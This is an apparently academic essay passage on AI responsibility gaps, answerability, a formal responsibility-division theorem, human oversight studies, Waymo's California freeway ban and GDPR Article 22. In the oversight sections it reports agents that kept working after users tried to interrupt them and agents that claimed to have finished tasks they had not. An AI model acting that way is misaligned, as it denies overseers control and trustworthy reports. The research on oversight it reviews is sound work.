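Some of the disagreement about responsibility gaps is older than AI. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to a dispute over whether people are held responsible because they already are, or whether the practice of holding them responsible makes them so. Sparrow takes the first view, and looks for a human with the right kind of control. On the second view, a society has more freedom to decide who must answer for a machine. That freedom must have limits, because, as Oimann and Tollon observe, young children would not become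 responsible if most people started to blame them.

### What it means to be answerable

Several philosophers separate the duty to answer from blame. Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility in a 1996 essay. An act is attributable to people if it expresses their values, so others can judge their character by it. People are accountable for an act if others may make demands of them and penalise them for not complying. Suppose a manager chooses a cheap fraud-detection system over an accurate one. The choice is attributable to her if it shows how little she cares about false accusations. She is accountable for it if the people accused may demand better of her and penalise her.

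Angela Smith treats responsibility as mainly a matter of answerability. She describes answerable people as those whom others can intelligibly ask to justify their attitudes and conduct, a definition Kiener adopts in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). Saying what caused the conduct is not enough. A manager who said only that she was tired that day would have explained her choice without justifying it. David Shoemaker treats answerability as one of several kinds of responsibility and ties it to the quality of a person's judgement. In his view, people are answerable for an outcome if they still endorse their reason for acting as they did, or if it would make sense for them to review the decision and change how they make the next one.

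The two accounts work well for the manager, who made a judgement she can defend or regret, but less well when nobody's judgement was at fault. Kiener illustrates this with Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver endorses no reason for hitting the child, and there is nothing he should change about his driving, so Shoemaker holds that he is not answerable for the death. By the same reasoning, careful engineers would not be answerable for a harm they could not have foreseen, so nobody would owe an explanation for it, just as nobody would be to blame.

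### Strict moral answerability

Kiener disagrees about the driver. He argues for strict moral answerability, which holds without fault. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if two conditions are met:

- Causation: the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- Obligation: the person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The driver caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people. The parents can therefore demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and describe the precautions he took. He may only be able to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks that the driver owes the parents this answer even if they already know that he was careful. Evidence of care makes no difference under strict liability in law, but here the driver can use it to avoid blame and penalties.

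Kiener bases his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and did not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The lorry driver did everything he had to do, but his precautions did not achieve their aim, so he should do the next best thing. By answering the family, he avoids the disrespect and further harm he would cause if he called the death bad luck and said that it had nothing to do with him.

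Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect after such accidents, not as a conclusive argument. A critic could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents but say that he owes them compassion, as any decent person would, and isn't responsible for the death. On that view, the parents can only hope that he gets in touch, whereas if he owes them an answer, they can insist on one.

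*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people who set an AI agent's rules before it starts work. The paper's example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for her to check each one. Suppose the agent sends a student's unpublished results to a journalist. The leader never saw the message and may have written sensible rules, but she would still have to answer to the student because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

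### Too many people to ask

If Kiener is right, many people are usually answerable for harm from AI. In one of his examples, Carol, a software engineer, designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear. The software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable because they contributed to the crash and were obliged to guard against crashes. The same may be true of the testers, the interface designers, the safety consultants, the regulators and the company's executives.

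The involvement of many others does not excuse Carol. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, in which each additional person leaves a smaller slice for everyone else. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, or whom the victim should approach first, but not whether that person is answerable.

The causation condition excludes some people. Suppose Dan's settings make the car accelerate and crash, and Carol's backup system has a fault that would have made it accelerate anyway. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable for this crash, because Carol's fault had no effect. That may be right about this crash, but the victim would have good reason to want to hear from Carol too, since her backup system could cause the next one.

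According to Kiener, there is an abundance of responsibility, which creates a dilemma. Holding everyone answerable is impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that somebody volunteer. Kiener (2022) had earlier asked whether people could close a responsibility gap simply by taking responsibility. An obvious objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If there is already an abundance, volunteers do not have to create any. They are already answerable, and by stepping forward they give others permission to single them out.

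The claim about injustice seems stronger for punishment than for answers. It would be unfair to imprison one engineer for a failure that fifty people contributed to. Asking that engineer to explain what happened is a much smaller burden, and the engineer already owes an explanation. If nobody volunteers, it may therefore be acceptable to choose one person to speak for the rest.

Some critics will say the gap in blame remains. Kiener answers that it is unclear why people would also need blame once they have a fair and workable way of getting answers, though an investigation may still find somebody at fault. This works better for families who want acknowledgement than for people like Bauserman, who needed someone to cancel a debt.

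### Whether many answers are easier to get

If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, and thirty people in six organisations contributed to the accident, then on Kiener's account each of them owes the pedestrian an answer. One advantage of this is that if one engineer has died or refuses to talk, the pedestrian can still ask the others, and none of them may decline to answer just because someone else was also involved.

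But the pedestrian may have trouble finding any of the thirty. Whether Carol is answerable depends on whether her software contributed to the crash, and her employer probably has the evidence. All thirty could also truthfully say that they took care with their own part, and the pedestrian would still not know why the car had accelerated. Each might also wait for a colleague to speak first. With more answerable people, the pedestrian is more likely to get some answer, but perhaps not a complete one.

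A complete answer requires someone who can collect the partial ones. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule that could help choose that person. Under this rule, responsibility should go first to those who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit from it personally. Air Canada would fit this description, if we treat a company as a person, because it chose to let a chatbot answer its customers and presumably expected this to save money.

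Gong's view that every apparent gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions is doubtful. A volunteer might build a medical chatbot for a charity and expect nothing in return, and officials who automate a benefits agency may not expect any personal gain. It would be simpler to make the deployer answer first, whether or not it benefits. Affected people often know the deployer's name, and it can require its suppliers by contract to explain their parts.

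### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which, in some systems, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. They model a group of humans and AI agents that influence one another. For each type of outcome, every member of the group gets a share of the responsibility between 0 and 1. They then set out four axioms that an acceptable division must satisfy:

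1. Attributability: only members whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
2. Foreseeability Bound: no member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome, given what the member did and knew.
3. Non-Vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum above zero.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also needs a measure of how independent each AI agent is. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply them to isolate the part of the agent's behaviour that both departs from the supervisor's policy and rests on beliefs the supervisor cannot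 infer. An agent that scores 0.8 for executive autonomy and 0.7 for epistemic autonomy has a compound autonomy of 0.56.

The problem arises only in feedback loops that contain both humans and AI agents. A doctor and a diagnostic system form such a loop if the system advises the doctor and then adapts to what the doctor does. Tibebu and Shemtaga write C_min for the smallest such loop and |C_min| for its number of members. When a group has several AI agents in such loops, Tibebu and Shemtaga use the lowest compound autonomy among those agents.

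The proof is short. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the compound autonomy. By the Foreseeability Bound, that is also the most responsibility any member can have. The shares therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − compound autonomy). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

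compound autonomy > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity. For one doctor and one diagnostic system, |C_min| is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the system's compound autonomy is 0.56, each can have a share of at most 0.44. The two shares then total at most 0.88, leaving at least 0.12 that belongs to nobody.

The threshold rises with the size of the smallest loop, because each additional member brings another share of up to 0.44:

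| Members in the smallest loop | Threshold | Largest possible total at a compound autonomy of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.40 |

So if the two-member loop gained a third member, the missing 0.12 would disappear, although nobody could foresee the outcome any better than before. This is a strange result for anyone who worries about the problem of many hands. It follows from adding up the members' foresight as if each supplied a separate part of the responsibility, when two doctors who can foresee the same thing may know no more together than either does alone.

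Tibebu and Shemtaga work through invented examples. A hospital system with a loop of three has a compound autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67. A group of trading agents, also with a loop of three, scores 0.621, just below the threshold. Raising its score to 0.7 would leave a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. In a policy-drafting system, the AI agents get no feedback from the officials who review their work, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups, which all behaved as the formula predicts. They note that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

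### Problems with the proof

The limit on foresight is questionable. Suppose a trading agent loses money on nine days out of ten. Its owner can foresee a loss with a probability of about 0.9 without being able to predict a single trade. Yet according to the theorem, a compound autonomy of 0.56 would limit the owner's foresight to 0.44. A more detailed derivation in the paper's appendix includes a term for the outcome's prior probability, but the main proof omits it. With that term included, the shares could add up to 1, so the theorem does not hold for every case it is supposed to cover.

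The axioms also conflict in cases that involve no AI. When the lorry driver set out, the probability that he would hit a child was perhaps one in a million. The Foreseeability Bound would limit his share of the responsibility to one in a million, and nobody else could have foreseen the accident much better, so the shares would add up to far less than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. A company therefore can't infer from a score below the threshold that responsibility for its system's accidents will be easy to divide.

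Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that audits and explanations cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. But a tool that helped the doctor understand what the diagnostic system has inferred would lower the system's epistemic autonomy. If that fell from 0.7 to 0.6, the compound autonomy would be 0.48, just under the threshold. They count this as a reduction in autonomy, but the hospital would have achieved it by making the system more transparent.

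### What the theorem leaves open

Even with a repaired proof, the theorem would rule out only one way of organising responsibility, in which each person has a separate share, limited by their foresight, and the shares add up to exactly 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this "single-locus" accountability, although the shares may go to several people.

On Kiener's account, Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, so responsibility does not have to be divided into shares that add up to 1. A person can also be strictly answerable without having been able to foresee the particular outcome. The unassigned 0.12 may be a problem for a court that wants to apportion blame, but it would not excuse the doctor from talking to the patient.

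Tibebu and Shemtaga also allow for joint responsibility. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members, citing as precedent legal rules that make each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

The model contains humans and AI agents but no organisations. A hospital can commit to answering for whatever its doctors and diagnostic systems do together, and set aside money for claims. A patient's family could then get an explanation and compensation from the hospital, even if the shares of everyone inside it added up to only 0.88.

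## Whether a human overseer can stop a system in time

Even a hospital that has promised to answer for its diagnostic system would rather catch a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Laws and company policies often give that job to a human overseer, assuming that a person who can stop a system will do so when it goes wrong. In March 2018, the person overseeing an automated car could have stopped it but did not do so in time.

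*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the seconds before a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car detected the pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software had no way of classifying a jaywalker, so for the next 4.1 seconds it treated the pedestrian as another vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the employee with 0.2 seconds left. The employee, who had been looking down for about six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

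### What an overseer needs

The driver could have braked at any time, but the warning came too late to be useful, since people take about 0.2 seconds to react. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but Chiodo and colleagues point out that this driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. Uber also expected its drivers to hold their hands over the wheel without touching it, because touching it would switch off the self-driving mode.

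To refuse a machine's output, an overseer needs five things:

- Information: what the system is about to do, how confident it is and where it tends to fail.
- Time: long enough to understand the case and act before the output takes effect.
- Competence: the knowledge to recognise a wrong output.
- Authority: the power to stop or change the output, and the knowledge that one has it.
- No penalty: freedom to use that power without harming one's own career.

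*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases that the system is known to get wrong, and warns about workplaces that measure throughput. Suppose an insurer expects a reviewer to process 200 claims a day, and each disagreement with the software takes 20 minutes to write up. The reviewer has the authority to disagree every time, but will miss the target by doing so often.

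Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers some of this list. As Baum and colleagues explain, it requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The Uber driver already had a brake, so a stop button would not have helped.

AI agents are even harder to stop in time because they may finish a chain of actions before a person can intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that continue after the user tries to interrupt them. An error can also spread before anyone notices it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault went out in more than 170 apps.

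### Three ways to involve a human

Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out, to describe how much influence an overseer has. They model a system with human oversight as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source called an oracle (here, a person), and continue with the answer. A query is "real" if different answers would leave the machine with different sets of possible outputs. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, but that option does not by itself make a query real.

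They distinguish three arrangements, each corresponding to a different mathematical object. A problem "reduces" to the oracle if the machine can solve it using the oracle.

| Arrangement | Real queries | Formal equivalent | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function, whose result does not depend on the person | Offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
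| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | Many-one reduction | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | Several, perhaps without a fixed limit | Turing reduction | Consults the driver about timing, stops and types of route as it plans |

The Uber driver was a trivial monitor. "Trivial" describes the person's influence on the computation, and the job may still be vital. The emergency stop may be enough if the person's only aim is to prevent a harmful output.

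Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless prefer involved interaction. Each question the machine asks gives the person some idea of what it is doing, so one large opaque computation becomes several smaller ones. Questions can also make a choice manageable. A route planner could ask 20 yes-or-no questions instead of presenting a final list of more than a million options, one for each combination of answers. But a long exchange can tire people, and they may answer many questions without thinking about them.

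The model leaves out time because it treats the human as an oracle that answers instantly. It therefore doesn't distinguish a driver who has 0.2 seconds' warning from one who has 20. Chiodo and colleagues recognize that people do not behave like oracles, and say designers should always use the model together with a list of practical failures, such as late warnings, fatigue and a lack of courage.

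They also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it. When a person is closely involved, the interaction leaves a record of questions and answers that helps explain the result. But each answer affects what the machine does next, so it is hard to say which one led to a failure. If the person makes only the final choice, their contribution is clear, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

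The trade-off is plausible, but calling it "unavoidable" seems too strong. Suppose a loan officer answers thirty questions before a system rejects an applicant. If the bank has kept the answers, it can change one, run the system again and see whether the rejection stands. The machines in the model are deterministic, so this would work until the changed answer led to a question the officer had never answered. The bank could recover some of the attribution this way.

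### Whether overseers notice errors

Many policies assume that a human will improve a machine's decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to make up for the machine's weaknesses, but they may end up with the weaknesses of both, a slower machine and a human with no time to think.

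Crootof and colleagues cite Ben Green's work for the figure of more than forty US government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Green also catalogued how such oversight fails. Some overseers approve outputs without reviewing them, and some lose skills they no longer practise. It also seems odd to ask people to correct a system that an organisation adopted because it was supposed to outperform people. Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to treat the human and the machine as one system and to start by stating what the human is there to do, because someone who is there to correct errors needs different support from someone who is there to slow the process down.

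Green also lists automation bias as a failure, meaning the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. One way to measure it is to count how often people abandon a correct answer after wrong advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathology.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

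| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. According to the review, the figures cannot be carried over directly to a working hospital because the system was simulated.

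Other studies find much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered once, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was below 10 percent in both groups. This rate covers only cases where people follow bad advice, so it leaves out problems they miss because the system raised no alarm, as happened in the Uber car.

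*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and some reason to finish quickly. This suggests that laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias, although the radiologists were also experts doing close to their normal work.

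A randomised trial of a medical chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is also encouraging. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who used the chatbot from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments. But the comparison does not show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

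People seem to miss errors more often when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when correcting them took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

### Overseeing an agent's work

An agent may take many steps before it presents a result, so there is more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Across three conditions, each participant received correct code, code with a defect that made a check fail visibly, and code with a defect that passed every check whose result they could see. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent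 defects and remained highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users and heard why people stop checking. One said they become "mindless" after seeing the system do a good job. Another started verifying again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People may therefore check a reliable system less and be less prepared for its rare errors.

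Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over at any point, but the person and the agent together still got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when working out the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

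For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than users of the old display. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they give designers reason to test whether a clearer display helps people find errors or only reassures them.

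### What users of a coding agent do

Participants in a laboratory have less at stake than people at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use, mainly of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when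 needed.

This may be right, but an interruption is not always a refusal. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user already had enough help. The study does not measure how many of the agent's errors users caught. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks. If the agent makes more mistakes on those tasks, experienced users could interrupt almost twice as often as beginners and still miss a larger share of the mistakes.

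Anthropic also looked at tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes, on its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the data sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

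The study covers far more people than any experiment could, and it uses records of their actions instead of relying on their memory. But all of the data come from one provider, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. The API data consist of single actions that Anthropic cannot link into sessions, and customers may have reviewers whom Anthropic cannot see. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls and almost all use of Claude Code. Code is easier to test than a legal opinion or a diagnosis, so supervision may be different in other fields.

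Part of the difference between beginners and experienced users may come from who kept using the agent rather than from what they learned. The auto-approval figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments give the conclusion some support, since people can approve a step without evaluating it. Requiring approval also would not give a tired person more energy to evaluate each step. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent depends on the task's perceived risk, their trust in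 the agent, and their time and energy.

### Meaningful human control

A person might control a system without watching each action. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", and Baum and colleagues adopt them. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

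A system can track some reasons and not others. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to the reason to brake now or let a pedestrian cross, but not to the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues call the immediate reasons "proximal" and the broader plans and values behind them "distal".

They think agents are especially likely to fail on distal reasons. The research leader's email agent, for example, might reasonably decline a student's request for a meeting because the slot is taken. But student requests tend to come at short notice, so over a week the agent might turn away mostly students, even though the leader regards supervising them as one of her main duties. An overseer who approved each refusal separately could easily miss the pattern.

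### Setting the rules beforehand

Baum and colleagues therefore propose anticipatory oversight, in which the overseer does much of the work before the agent starts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules leave a case open, and the conditions under which it must hand control back to a human. These might include high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a gradual drift in its behaviour. After the agent has run, she reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. She would still step in while the agent is running, but mainly when one of the handover conditions is met.

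In the example, the research leader could write that supervision requests take priority over interviews with journalists, and that the agent must ask her before it declines the same student twice. Baum and colleagues identify four ways for such a scheme to fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The person who set it |
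| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the records properly, or the system does not produce usable ones | The person who set the agenda, or the provider |

One objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control, because a company could write an agenda, hold regular inspections and change nothing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not prevent this, but they argue that the safeguards make the illusion easier to identify. In their view, an agenda containing real reasons looks different from a checklist, reading records for patterns is different from filing them, and the overseer remains answerable however complete the paperwork is.

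The inspection stage looks like the weakest part, because it relies on the same attention that failed in the experiments. The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Inspection also comes after the event, so it can protect the next student but not the one the agent has already turned away.

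Conditions for handing back control are more promising, since software can apply them even when the overseer is tired. The coding-tool company Cursor uses something similar. Restricted environments and lists of permitted commands cover many of its agents' actions, and a classifier reviews those that need judgement. The classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason, and the agent can often find a safer way. In this mode, the software interrupts the user at least once in only about 7 percent of chats. The interruptions that Anthropic counted did not come from the software. Cursor's figures don't measure how many harmful actions the tool lets through.

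Baum and colleagues set out what good oversight requires but did not test whether people can do it. They say that if current systems cannot meet the requirements, organisations should postpone high-risk deployments rather than lower the standard.

### Stopping a whole fleet

An overseer of one car or one agent may have only seconds to notice a problem. A regulator who oversees thousands of identical cars can use what happened to a few of them to stop the rest. California did this in November 2026 with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

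Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the company began restoring freeway rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix. On November 5, a date given in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

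On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company then paused freeway driving in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

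Scale made this refusal easier in two ways. Waymo's cars run on common software, so a fault in three of them is evidence about the whole fleet, whereas three human drivers entering a construction site would be little evidence about other drivers. The department could also add a restriction to the company's permit instead of stopping the cars one by one. It had six days rather than 0.2 seconds, and it had the authority to keep the restriction in place until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem.

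Six days was still too late to keep those three cars out of the closure, and it was partly luck that nobody was hurt. The earlier pause had not solved the problem either. Stopping a fleet also cancels every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have gone nowhere near a construction site.

This kind of stop also depends on someone recognizing that separate errors are connected. Michigan's unemployment agency could have switched off its fraud software with one decision, but the software's errors were harder to notice than Waymo's. A car in a construction zone is easy to see and film, whereas each false accusation of fraud went to one person, who had no way of knowing about the others.

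California now has a faster option for emergencies. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials close an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident. Cars already inside must leave, no more may enter, and a company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended. Officials at a fire would have to contact the companies, but not work out how to stop each car.

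## Whether the people affected can refuse an automated decision

When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, a regulator refused them on behalf of everyone who used those roads. People affected by an automated decision may also want to refuse it themselves, but Uber drivers in France had little chance to do so. The company's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

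After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch Data Protection Authority took up the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined the company's practices between 2018 and 2022 and fined Uber 825 million euros, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no human reviewed them and that Uber has appealed. The drivers got no warning, so they could not refuse the decisions before the app locked them out.

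### Four ways to refuse

Suppose that Maria applies for a loan from a bank that scores applicants by software. She could refuse in four ways:

| Refusal | What Maria asks for | What it may cost her |
|---|---|---|
| No machine processing | The bank keeps her data out of the scoring software | The bank may have no other way to assess her |
| Human decision | A loan officer decides | She may wait days instead of minutes, and the officer may be less accurate or more prejudiced |
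| Human review | The software decides, and an officer reconsiders if she objects | The rejection stands in the meantime, and she has to argue her case to someone who has seen the software's answer |
| Leaving | She withdraws her application | She gets no loan, and the next bank may use the same score |

Whether a human makes a decision or only reviews it afterwards matters most when the harm is immediate. An Uber driver keeps working until somebody has looked at the evidence if a human has to decide, but loses income while waiting for a review, even if the review goes in their favour.

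A person needs no legal right to leave, but leaving helps only those who have an alternative. Bauserman could not have claimed his unemployment benefits from a competing agency in Michigan.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone, and a European directive extended the principle in 1995.

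According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Most online advertising falls outside the rule.

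Article 22 therefore restricts decisions more than processing. The bank can put Maria's data through its software if a loan officer then makes the decision. In 2017 guidance, European data protection authorities said the officer's involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review". But the experiments on automation bias suggest that even a conscientious officer may follow a wrong score, so meaningful involvement doesn't guarantee an independent judgement.

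There are three exceptions. A company or agency can leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If Maria's bank can show that automated scoring is necessary for the loan contract, she loses the right to a human decision and has a right to human review instead. If the bank relies on her consent, she can withhold it, but she then cannot get a loan there unless the bank offers another way to apply. People dealing with a government agency may have different safeguards, because the law that authorises the automation also sets them.

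Article 22 can be read as a prohibition or as a right that people have to invoke, and the 2017 guidance treats it as a prohibition. On that reading, a company breaks the law as soon as its software makes a decision outside the three exceptions, whether or not anyone objects. If Article 22 were only a right to invoke, the company could carry on until someone objected, which would be little help to drivers who did not know that a decision was coming.

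### When a score counts as a decision

A lender might use a credit score that another company calculated. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, produces scores that banks and others use to judge whether people will pay. In a case before the EU Court of Justice, an applicant had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender unfavourable information. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions.

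The court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise an applicant could face a bureau that had made no decision and a lender that could not explain the score. The ruling brought credit bureaus within Article 22, as Rijo notes.

This gives Maria somebody else to approach, but even if an employee at the bureau corrected her score, the bank would still have to reconsider her application before she could get a loan. Whether the test is met also depends on how the bank uses the score. If the bank rejects nearly everyone below a certain score, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If its officers also weigh income, savings and a conversation with the applicant, the answer is less obvious, and the bank has most of the evidence about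 what its officers do.

### The Digital Omnibus

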